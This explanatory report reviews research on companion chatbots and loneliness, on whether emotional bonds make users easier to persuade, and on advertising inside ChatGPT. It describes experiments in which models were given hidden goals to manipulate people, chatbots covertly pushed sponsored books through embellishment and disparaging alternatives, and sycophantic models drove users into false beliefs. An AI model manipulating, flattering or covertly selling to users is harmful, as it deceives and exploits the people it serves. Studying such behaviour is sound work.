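| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 1,131 Character.AI users, one survey | Nothing | Companionship use linked to lower well-being |

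### How a chat can help tonight and not next month

De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a caring chatbot. The longer trials don't necessarily contradict this, because the experiments mostly measured how people felt just before and just after a chat, and the relief may not last. In Li's trial, students' negative mood eased after they texted Sam, but at the end of two weeks the same students were as lonely as the diary writers.

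A man might score 37 out of 100 for loneliness. Each evening a conversation with a chatbot lowers his score to 31, but by the next day it is back at 37, so after a month he is no less lonely than when he started. If the conversations replaced a few dinners out, his usual score might rise to 38. A researcher who questions him right after a conversation would correctly record a six-point improvement, and one who questions him at the end of the month would correctly find him one point lonelier.

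What counts as "doing nothing" also depends on how long a study lasts. In the short experiment, people who did nothing sat idle for 15 minutes and became lonelier, so almost any pleasant activity would have looked good by comparison. In the French trial, people who did nothing special had a month of ordinary life, with dinners, phone calls and friends. Study length also matters when chatbots are compared with people. A 15-minute chat with a stranger relieved loneliness about as much as a chatbot did, but over two weeks a stranger can become someone to have lunch with.

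Confiding in a chatbot may also make people want to do it again. In the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. They also examined a 28-day study of 981 people that they ran with OpenAI, evidently the same trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

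This could explain why people who find relief in talking to a chatbot in the evenings end up having fewer dinners with friends. But someone who says she would rather tell a chatbot about a bad day may still see her friends as often as before. The French trial is better evidence of whether people see their friends less, because it counted meals and meetings, though only from people's own reports.

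### Who seems most at risk

People who badly want company may be the most affected. In the Replika trial, those with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano measured the size of this effect regardless of whether people considered it good or bad, so lonely users might have the most to gain as well as the most to lose. In the Character.AI survey, using the app for company and disclosing a lot were associated with lower well-being. That suggests loss more than gain, but self-selection could explain it too.

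In the Hamburg survey, the link between personal chats and loneliness was strongest among men and young people. Zhao and colleagues found that a break from AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. They suggest that the chatbot may become a bigger part of people's routines over the years. If so, a month-long trial with new users will underestimate the later effects.

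People with nobody else to talk to, the group supporters of chatbots have most in mind, might do better than the average French participant because they have no dinners with friends to lose. But the argument that a chatbot is better than no company at all has not been properly tested. The students in Li's trial were mostly not very lonely, and the New York pilot cannot settle the question either.

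Heavy users are also missing from the trials. Most trials asked participants to chat for five to fifteen minutes a day, and assigning anyone to several hours would be hard to justify. Paying heavy users to stop is more acceptable, but Zhao's team recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to get through an evening without a chatbot would probably have refused. Sudden closures, like those in China, offer another way to study such people if researchers have measured their well-being beforehand.

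Commercial companion apps have had little testing either. Guingrich and Graziano used Replika, but they paid people to take part, and participants used it for only ten minutes a day. A typical customer chooses the app herself, may pay for it and can use it all night. The French participants chose their own tools, but the researchers gave them general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT as examples.

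None of these trials set out to study children, although many children confide in AI too. Few parents or ethics boards would let researchers give a lonely 13-year-old a companion chatbot for a month. Most of what researchers know about younger users still comes from surveys and teenagers' online posts.

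## Does an emotional bond make people easier to persuade?

An emotional bond with a chatbot could plausibly make people easier to persuade. Chatbots can shift the opinions of strangers, and they do it less well when people distrust them. But no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to a lasting relationship with a chatbot and then measured whether it could persuade them more easily. The warning about confiding in a commercial product depends heavily on this untested idea.

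An emotional bond could make a chatbot more persuasive through trust, knowledge of the user, repeated contact and fear of losing the relationship. Suppose a companion chatbot recommends an expensive funeral plan to a widower who has talked to it every evening for a year. He may believe the recommendation because he trusts the chatbot. The chatbot may use his earlier remark that he dreads being a burden to his daughter. It can bring up the plan every night for weeks, whereas a salesman gets one visit. And he may agree because he is afraid that refusing would spoil the relationship. Researchers have studied trust fairly closely. Their work on knowledge of the user has mostly involved facts such as age and political party, and their work on repeated contact has mostly covered a few short chats. They have hardly studied the fear of loss.

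### How far chatbots persuade strangers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved people's agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

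Much of the persuasion came from facts. Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Of the eight techniques tested, the closest to what a companion chatbot does was "deep canvassing", in which a persuader draws out someone's experiences and listens without judging. It was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

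Opinions about candidates are harder to shift. In a *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign.

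Older reviews found AI about as persuasive as people, but newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's views on British policy by about 13 points, while the debaters moved them by about 8. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

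That limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. With the slower version, people's ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 7 points, and their ratings of its arguments fell by 12. Checkable claims therefore seem to have mattered more than rapport, although people don't build much rapport in a 14-minute chat with a stranger. False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

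Chatbots can also change what strangers do with their money. In the same project, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and an AI raised more than professional fundraisers did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. A company therefore does not need an emotional bond to influence its users, but it is still unclear how much a bond would add.

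### Trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded on that fifth question.

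| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who could see the adviser's mistakes became much harder to persuade. Students who could not see them were no harder to persuade when the adviser had been wrong four times in a row than when it had been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). This is worrying because people can rarely check whether personal advice was right. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister may never find out whether it advised her well.

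Jones and colleagues found that people's trust mostly started high and fell when they saw errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and learn to trust a good adviser. In the first conversation of a further experiment, an AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. One comparison suggested that a good record raised the success rate from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. If people already trust a chatbot this much when they first use it, an emotional bond may add little trust.

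A bond might still make people slower to stop trusting an adviser after it makes a mistake, as they often are with friends. The experiments can't show this, because the conversations typically lasted a minute or two, which is too short for people to grow fond of the adviser.

Other evidence confirms that distrust weakens persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had first received a message about its political bias. This is useful evidence because the researchers changed what people believed about the chatbot instead of only asking how much they trusted it.

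But trusting a chatbot's competence is different from trusting it emotionally, which is closer to what a companion offers. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, separated the two. They asked 407 British adults to set a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants first read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some were warm, with praise and emojis, and some related their explanations to the person's job or hobbies.

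The plain version was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but a version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. People who trusted the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust moved less. Neither warmth nor tailoring changed either kind of trust, so changes in trust can't explain their effects.

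The results are evidence against the idea that friendliness makes a chatbot persuasive, but emojis and "Great question" do little to reproduce the bond a user might form over a year of companionship. People may also prefer a reserved expert on a subject like a flood budget. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so being persuaded may have led them to see the assistant as competent. More than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they got.

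Emotion may affect decisions without increasing trust. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Their overall personality did not affect donations. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and still tended to give more. If that tendency is real, a company could profit from a chatbot that makes people feel bad, even if they trust it less.

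The one hint in the other direction is that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The advisers chose when to flatter, so this does not show that flattery caused people to give in, but companion chatbots have plenty of opportunities to use it.

### Knowledge of a person's weaknesses

Tailoring a message to its reader has added surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of personalising chatbots' arguments, using people's initial opinions, their reasons and details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

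Yazan and colleagues report that Lin's team found no significant difference when they compared personalisation with a group that received no personalised answers. Before they added that group, personalisation had looked like the most effective strategy in three of their experiments. Some other researchers have reported larger benefits, particularly from matching messages to someone's psychological profile, so the question remains open.

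The experiments on personalisation mostly used facts an advertiser could buy, such as a person's age and how they vote. People who confide in chatbots reveal more private things, such as lying awake worrying about a daughter. A chatbot also has little use for a private fear when it is making a political argument. The small effects therefore weaken the claim that any personal data makes a chatbot irresistible, but they don't show much about how persuasive a chatbot could be if it used what people confide.

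*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to the one critics fear. Its 233 participants made imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some consulted a neutral assistant, and others used one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. On emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. On financial decisions, the figures were about 61% and 28% (the paper's summary gives 36% for the neutral assistant).

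People made fewer bad switches on emotional problems than on financial ones, whether the assistant was manipulative or neutral. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are less susceptible on emotional matters, perhaps because they rely on their own intuition, but manipulation increased the rate of bad switches by about 30 percentage points on both kinds of problem. People may also have been less suspicious on emotional problems, where 8% to 10% of the manipulative assistants' users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% to 29% on financial problems.

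An assistant given a hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics was no more effective than one given only the hidden aim. But participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful financial choices, which fits the worry that vulnerable people are easier to manipulate. For good ethical reasons, the researchers had screened out anyone whose health made them vulnerable to distress, so the trial did not include the people with the most vulnerabilities to exploit.

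### Repeated contact

The persuasive effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A companion chatbot could renew the effect before it faded, which would give it an advantage over a campaigner who calls once.

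How much this would matter depends on whether the effects add up. Suppose a chatbot argues for the same thing once a month, each conversation moves someone 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next. The total shift just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, eventually leveling off at about 17. Repetition would then maintain the shift without increasing it indefinitely. More frequent conversations could raise that limit, but people might also tire of the argument or start to suspect a motive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

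One of Jones's experiments tested whether an adviser's success changed over five conversations. Without feedback, it showed no steady change, so repetition alone did not make people more compliant. But the conversations covered five separate questions in one sitting, and a companion might return to one subject over months. In a British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people relied on a chatbot more when they discussed personal matters. This suggests that a month of contact may matter more than an hour, although relying on a chatbot is not the same as giving in to it.

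### Fear of losing the relationship

No experiment seems to have tested whether fear of losing a chatbot makes people comply with its requests. The nearest evidence concerns guilt and fear in conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a risky investment. In one condition, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics.

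In the policy conversations, those instructions raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 9% to 30%, but people were no more likely to change their opinions. The instructions did make the model more persuasive on some measures in the financial and health experiments. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's views and behaviour, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. Guilt did not necessarily backfire, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting.

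A guilt trip that would be easy to ignore from a stranger might hurt when it comes from a companion chatbot, because the user wants the relationship to continue. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or romance, and they name both as subjects for further work.

Fear of losing a companion chatbot, if it influences people at all, probably does more to keep them paying than to change their opinions. Cancelling a subscription would end the relationship, so a plea not to cancel appeals directly to that fear. A lonely man has less obvious reason to fear losing his companion over a choice of hotel, unless the chatbot acts hurt when he ignores its advice.

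### Warmth, agreement and delusional spirals

A warm chatbot could mislead people without making them easier to persuade, because warmth can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five language models to sound warmer, then asked them questions with known answers, including medical ones. The warm versions gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

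The researchers also trained two of the models to sound cold, and these stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so retraining alone did not cause the extra mistakes. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that the work has since appeared in *Nature*. The study tested models, not their effect on people. But the students in Jones's experiments often failed to resist bad advice, and a sad user may be no better at resisting a wrong answer that is kindly worded.

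A chatbot's agreement can shift beliefs even when everything it says is true. In work from MIT published in 2026, Kartik Chandra and colleagues modelled this mathematically, using an imaginary user who reasons perfectly and a sycophantic chatbot that favours replies supporting whatever she already thinks. In their simulations, the user can become very confident of something false, which they call "delusional spiralling". The effect persists when the chatbot cannot state falsehoods, and also when the user knows that it may be sycophantic.

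The reason is that the chatbot can choose which truths to mention. A perfect reasoner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a diet cures migraines, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot tells her about a real study with a favourable result, and she thinks she would be twice as likely to hear of such a study if the diet worked than if it didn't. Her odds double to 2 to 9, or 18%. After five such studies they are 32 to 9, or 78%. If there were also five equally strong unfavourable studies, hearing about them would have brought her back to 10%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has treated a selection of favourable studies as a fair sample. As she becomes more convinced and says so, the chatbot has a stronger view to agree with.

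The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. It also assumes no affection for the chatbot, and no trust beyond taking its facts at face value. A bond could make the spiral worse by keeping the conversation going, or by replacing the friend who would have mentioned the other studies. But agreement reinforces what the user already believes, so it helps a sponsor mainly when the user is already inclined to buy. Selling her something she had not considered takes ordinary persuasion.

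### The missing experiment

One experiment did vary something like rapport. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people discussed a topic with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the person and the other agent. People's attitudes changed most when the second agent was persuaded and the session had begun with an icebreaker. But a few minutes of small talk is very different from a relationship, and much of the effect came from seeing the second agent agree.

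A proper test could build on the British trial, which assigned people to warm or cold chatbots for a month. At the end, each chatbot would recommend something harmless, such as one of two similar charities, and another group would get the same recommendation from a chatbot they had never used. If people followed the warm chatbot more often than the cold one, warmth built up over time would be the likely cause. If they followed both familiar chatbots more often than the new one, familiarity would matter regardless of warmth. Researchers could separately test the effect of using people's weaknesses by letting only some of the chatbots draw on what participants had confided earlier.

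An emotional bond could make people easier or harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, which suggests that experiments with strangers underestimate how persuasive a companion could be. Jones and colleagues add that such experiments could overestimate it, because someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to catch its mistakes. For example, a widower whose companion has forgotten his wife's name may take its views on funeral plans less seriously than a new user would.

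## Does advertising inside conversations steer people, and do they notice?

When a chatbot steers people towards a sponsor's product, most of them do not notice. In an experiment by researchers at Princeton University, 61% of people chose a sponsored e-book when a chatbot argued for one, compared with 22% when a search page listed sponsored books first. ChatGPT does not currently promote products in this way. Its ads appear below the answers, and in the experiment prominent placement alone made little difference. The effect of advertising in chat seems to depend mostly on whether the chatbot itself promotes the product.

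### How ChatGPT picks an ad

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free and Go plans. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the main format as a single labelled ad below a response. An example in the launch announcement shows a user planning a potluck dinner, with an ad for an enchilada kit below ChatGPT's tips.

Several pieces of software choose the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes roughly these steps:

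1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove duplicates and ads that break targeting or policy rules, and further checks assess how relevant and engaging each ad is likely to be.
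4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The language model does not make this decision.
5. A last check can hold back an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the nominating model searches for signs of what a person wants across several messages. A user might mention a June wedding, then a tight budget, then sore feet. The user never asks for a product, but together the messages suggest cheap, comfortable shoes. A search engine that used only the latest query would probably miss this.

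OpenAI considers relevance as well as price in the auction. Its guide for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Such auctions often rank ads by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click, though OpenAI's formula may differ. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 and 2% of users are likely to click its ad, while a supermarket bids $5 and 1% are likely to click. A thousand views would earn OpenAI $60 from the meal-kit company and $50 from the supermarket, so the meal-kit company would win despite its lower bid.

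According to OpenAI, the software that picks ads is separate from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. By default, the model has no access to the ad below its response, so it can't promote that ad. Users can share an ad with ChatGPT to discuss it, and OpenAI promises that advertisers do not influence the reply. If this account is accurate, the design would make it hard for a sponsor's message to get into the answers by accident.

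However, separate incentives shape the ad software. At launch, OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first and did not mention bids. OpenAI reported that by the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or aimed for a result such as a purchase. Barcay worries that training could teach a chatbot to sell when someone is weakest. That worry fits the ad software better than ChatGPT, because the ad software is the part OpenAI can tune for sales. Tuning could lead it to show ads after the kinds of confessions that tend to be followed by more purchases, without changing a word of the answer.

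### Which conversations the ads can use

If ad personalisation is on, OpenAI may choose ads using a person's past chats, ChatGPT's memories of them and the ads they have clicked on or hidden. Users can turn this off. The system then relies on the current conversation and a few details such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Turning personalisation off therefore protects what someone confided last month, but not what they are typing now. (Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.)

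Advertisers do not receive these conversations. They see totals, such as how many people viewed or clicked on an ad. But if a user chooses to message an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages.

OpenAI bans ads near health, mental health and political topics, and does not currently accept political ads. To keep ads away from under-18s, it uses the age people give and a model that estimates age from clues such as what time of day they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. A teenager whom the model wrongly classifies as an adult could still see ads.

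Someone who writes that she has panic attacks is clearly discussing mental health, but it is less clear how the rule on sensitive topics applies to a woman whose boyfriend has just left her or a student who is sure he will fail chemistry. Constantin reports that guardrails check for emotional vulnerability before OpenAI places ads during image generation, which suggests that the company has thought about such cases.

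The rule also concerns where ads appear, and the help page does not specify whether a conversation about insomnia could influence the ad shown below a recipe a week later. The wording on health seems to have narrowed too. In February, OpenAI excluded "sensitive or regulated topics like health". The help page now refers to personal health, and allows some health and financial companies to advertise if they meet strict criteria. An ad might therefore appear below a question about the vitamins in spinach, where the original rule would have excluded it.

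### What advertisers get for their money

OpenAI's advertising business has kept growing since its revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but it also reports 63 in September, and adding 26 to that makes 89.

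Even so, OpenAI appears to be well short of its target. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company aimed to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. Even if ads had earned money at the August rate of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, from the first day, they would have brought in less than $600 million by the end of August. OpenAI would then have needed nearly $500 million a month for the rest of the year, about six times the August rate. A company in that position has a strong reason to look for ads that sell better, which is what Hitzig feared when she resigned.

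OpenAI also has unsold ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements with two firms whose software helps advertisers buy space. The unsold space may have ordinary causes, though it could also mean that advertisers doubt the ads work. OpenAI was introducing ads in dozens of countries within a few months, and advertisers there may have needed time to start buying. Many conversations also give advertisers little to sell. An OpenAI executive said in August that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. That would be about 200 million people, leaving 800 million who are not obviously shopping.

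OpenAI's published evidence that the ads work consists of favourable examples. One online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. A technology partner said that more than 80% of the visitors its ads brought from ChatGPT were new customers.

Neither example shows that the ads changed what people bought. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare tents, for instance, is probably about to buy one anyway. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on ads, and the people who click on them buy $3,000 worth of tents. If the shop would have made two-thirds of those sales without the ads, the ads produced only $1,000 of new sales, and the shop lost money after paying for the tents. Sales to new customers don't prove that the ads had an effect either, since those customers might have found the shop through an ordinary search.

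A better test would be to hide a shop's ads from a random group of users and compare how much that group and other users buy from the shop. OpenAI could run this test because it controls who sees each ad. The results would show whether the ads are profitable for advertisers and how much they steer people. Without such results, the best evidence comes from outside the company.

### An experiment with sponsored e-books

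*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two randomised experiments that Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro ran in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it afterwards.

The researchers secretly made a fifth of the books on offer "sponsored". They picked these books at random, so the sponsored ones were no better or worse than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

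- **Search placement.** Participants used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time. Two of the ten were sponsored and came first, without a label.
- **Chat placement.** Participants described what they wanted to a chatbot. Each of its searches produced five books, with the sponsored one first, and it described them all neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
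- **Persuasion with a label.** The researchers also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".
- **Concealed persuasion.** The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people change their minds. The table shows the results. The detection score, explained below, measures how well people picked out the promoted books.

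| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after the explanation (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 (no clear change) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference on its own to how often people chose sponsored books. When the chatbot put sponsored books first, people chose them about seven percentage points more often than the 20% expected by chance, so placement had some effect. But telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The researchers used five leading models from different companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no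 clear differences in how persuasive they were.

Labels had little effect. More than half of participants chose a sponsored book even when they had read a warning and could see which books were sponsored. The 5.7-point difference between persuasion with and without a label could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 12 points, which would be worth having.

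The two groups also took part at different times, the unlabelled one in January and the labelled one in February. The February experiment began on the day OpenAI launched its ads. If the news made people warier of chatbots that sell things, the labels may have been even less effective than they look.

### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who said no.

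In the persuasion condition, 22.3% noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The detection score is the product of the two:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%

When the chatbot concealed its aim, only 14.6% of people noticed bias, and they correctly identified the books it was pushing 68% of the time. The low score therefore comes almost entirely from people who suspected nothing.

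Some of the people who reported bias were probably guessing. On the search page, those who reported it identified the sponsored books with 24.4% accuracy, no better than chance. Dividing the score for search placement by that accuracy implies that about 12% of people there reported bias. By this estimate, open persuasion raised the share who reported bias by only about ten percentage points.

Labelling books "Sponsored" roughly doubled the detection score, but only to 35.1%. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, people who had been told to expect promotion may not have regarded it as bias, and so answered no to the first question. Either way, people seem to learn from a label that someone paid to promote a product, without discounting the advice that comes with it.

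Concealing the persuasion reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book to 40.7%, about 21 points above chance, compared with 41 points above chance for open persuasion. A company that cared only about short-term sales would therefore persuade openly, but one that was afraid of getting caught might accept half the effect in return for fewer suspicious customers.

Research on ads inside ordinary answers also suggests that they steer people. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) warn that undisclosed, personalised ads can influence what people buy. Many participants in their study said that the AI had influenced their decisions. These reports are weaker evidence of steering than the e-book choices, which were measured directly, because people are often wrong about what swayed them. Someone may blame the chatbot for a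 purchase she would have made anyway, or insist that she chose freely when she did not.

### Whether people regretted their choice

People who had been steered towards a book valued it about as much as anyone else did. Between 30% and 39% of people in each condition kept the book rather than taking the dollar, with no clear differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

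That reading is possible, but the same figures suggest that most people did not care much about their choice. Roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost about $7 on average. A chatbot can easily change which book someone picks if she has little interest in any of them, and she has no particular reason to regret it. People who talked to a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

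After people learned about the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Only about 35% had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was as large among people who had seen labels all along, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. In the search placement condition, hardly anyone changed their mind.

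People seem to tolerate a search page that puts paid results first, but some reject a recommendation once they learn that the adviser had a motive. A company could read this as a warning. Still, most people who had kept their book chose to keep it after learning this, so the risk of exposure may not deter companies much.

### How the chatbots sold the books

The researchers gave the chatbots a goal and let them choose their methods. They then compared how the chatbots described sponsored books and other books within the same conversation. A positive figure in the table means the chatbots used the tactic more often for sponsored books than for the others, and a negative figure means they used it less often.

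| Tactic | What the chatbot did | Difference under open persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Used superlatives and emotional language | +96 |
| Personalisation | Tied the book to the reader's own tastes or needs | +65 |
| Embellishment | Made the book sound better than its description did | +43 |
| Social proof | Pointed to the book's popularity with others | +33 |
| Hard fabrication | Made outright false claims | +3 |
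| Active hedging | Added caveats and warnings | −55 |
| Understated description | Gave a flat, brief description | −42 |

When the books carried sponsorship labels, the chatbots behaved almost the same way, but they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Casting doubt on the alternatives was more closely linked to people choosing a sponsored book than praising the sponsored book was. Active hedging about the other books best predicted that choice, followed by understated description and then personalisation. Praise did not predict it, probably because the chatbots praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, which left little variation to compare. The researchers did not control which tactics a chatbot used, so it is uncertain whether the tactics caused the choices. A chatbot may have hedged more about other books when a reader already seemed to like the sponsored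 one.

This would help to explain why so few people noticed. A reader who asks for a thriller might get a long explanation of why the sponsored book will keep her up all night, and then read that another is "solid, though some find it slow". Both remarks may be true. To spot the bias, she would have to notice how much less the chatbot wrote about the second book, and she has no neutral description to compare it with. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books.

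The chatbots became more even-handed when told to conceal their aim. The extra length fell to 29 words, the difference in personalisation halved to 33 points, and the use of flat descriptions of rival books as a tactic fell from 42 points to 8. The changes in tactics and language account for over 90% of the drop in persuasion. The chatbots mostly used the same tactics less, and do not seem to have found a cleverer way to persuade people in secret.

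The sales talk also differed from political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots changed political opinions mainly by supplying facts. In the book experiment, the language about sponsored books was slightly less analytical than that about other books. This may be because it is harder to argue for a novel with evidence than for a tax policy.

### Whether the result applies to real products

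Today's ChatGPT ads resemble the placement conditions, not the persuasion ones, because the model that writes the answer does not promote the product. They may steer choices even less than chat placement did, because OpenAI puts a labelled ad after the answer, whereas the researchers put the sponsored book first and gave it no label. But an ad can also prompt a purchase that someone had not intended to make, as the enchilada kit might for the person planning a potluck dinner. The experiment did not measure this effect, because everyone in it had to choose a book.

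The large effect may also shrink outside the experiment. The researchers asked participants not to search the web for the books, so they had little information beyond what the chatbot told them. Someone spending several hundred dollars on a washing machine can read reviews and compare prices, and has good reason to. On the other hand, the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser would pay to reach people who were likely to want the product, which should make persuasion easier.

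OpenAI's Sponsored Agents come closer to active persuasion, because users can tell the agent what matters to them and ask it questions. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels these conversations and is testing the agents with selected American advertisers. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes what appears to be an earlier version, which recommended products and collected potential customers' details.

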